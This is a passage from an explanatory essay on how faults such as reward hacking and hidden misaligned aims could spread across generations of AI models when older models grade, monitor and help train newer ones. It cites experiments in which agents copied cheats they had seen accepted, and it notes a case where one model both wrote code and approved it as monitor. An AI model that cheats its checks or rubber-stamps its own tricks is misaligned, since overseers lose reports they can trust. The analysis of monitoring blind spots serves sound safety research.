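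Models' results are much weaker on faults that have no ready-made test and so require judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, luck alone could move a score by about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) and found that two other new models scored near chance.

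A hidden wrong aim in a successor is probably the kind of fault that needs judgement. Chen and colleagues warn that automated researchers could be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people's mistakes would let the machines' errors go unnoticed. They chose measurable faults partly to avoid this danger.

### How a successor inherits a fault

A new model normally starts from random weights, so it does not automatically inherit its predecessor's faults. But older models now write practice tasks, grade answers and help write training code. If an older model fails to notice that a program only appears to solve its task, and grades it as correct, training makes the new model more likely to cheat in the same way.

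Models can also pick up cheating from examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat the checker had accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated after seeing it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. The agents worked side by side, so the results are not direct evidence that cheating passes from one generation of models to the next, but they suggest that developers should keep even rejected cheats out of the material that later models learn from.

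How many faults build up depends on whether successive checks miss the same ones. Suppose that building each generation introduces ten new serious faults, that each generation's check misses 10% of the faults present, and that any fault it misses passes to the next generation. If the checks are independent, the next check will probably catch a fault that the previous one missed. But if the systems that build and check the machines all share a blind spot, every later check will also miss the 10% that the first one missed.

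| Generation | Serious faults left, with independent checks | Serious faults left, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 10 |

These figures are averages. The chance that a particular fault in the seed gets past all ten checks is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion, if the checks are independent, and one in ten if they share a blind spot. The two cases look the same after one generation, so you can't tell from a good result on the first machine which one applies.

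The example assumes that an undetected fault always reaches the next generation. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the number of faults with a shared blind spot levels off at about two instead of rising to ten. Real checks also fall between the two extremes. Suppose each check misses 10% of the seed's faults, 1% because no check can detect them and 9% by chance. Ten checks would then remove nearly all the detectable faults but leave the undetectable 1%.

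Checks by AI systems are unlikely to be fully independent. Programs that students wrote separately failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, and models with similar training may have more in common than those students did. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each method's code and was also the monitor that approved it. If the model didn't classify a trick as cheating, it could both write the trick and approve it. Anthropic's risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

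A shared blind spot also makes a good track record weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. That experience is reassuring if later checks would have exposed what earlier ones missed. But if every check has the same blind spot, the company would see a long run of apparently sound models whether or not a fault had passed through all of them. The company also relies on other evidence, including experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly.

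Developers can partly test for a shared blind spot by planting known faults in a model and giving it to two checkers, though they can plant only the faults they have thought of. Two checkers that each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults should miss about 10 of the same ones if their errors are independent, and all 100 if their blind spots are identical. An overlap well above 10 is a reason to add a different kind of check, such as a rival company's model, an outside evaluator or a study of the model's internal workings.
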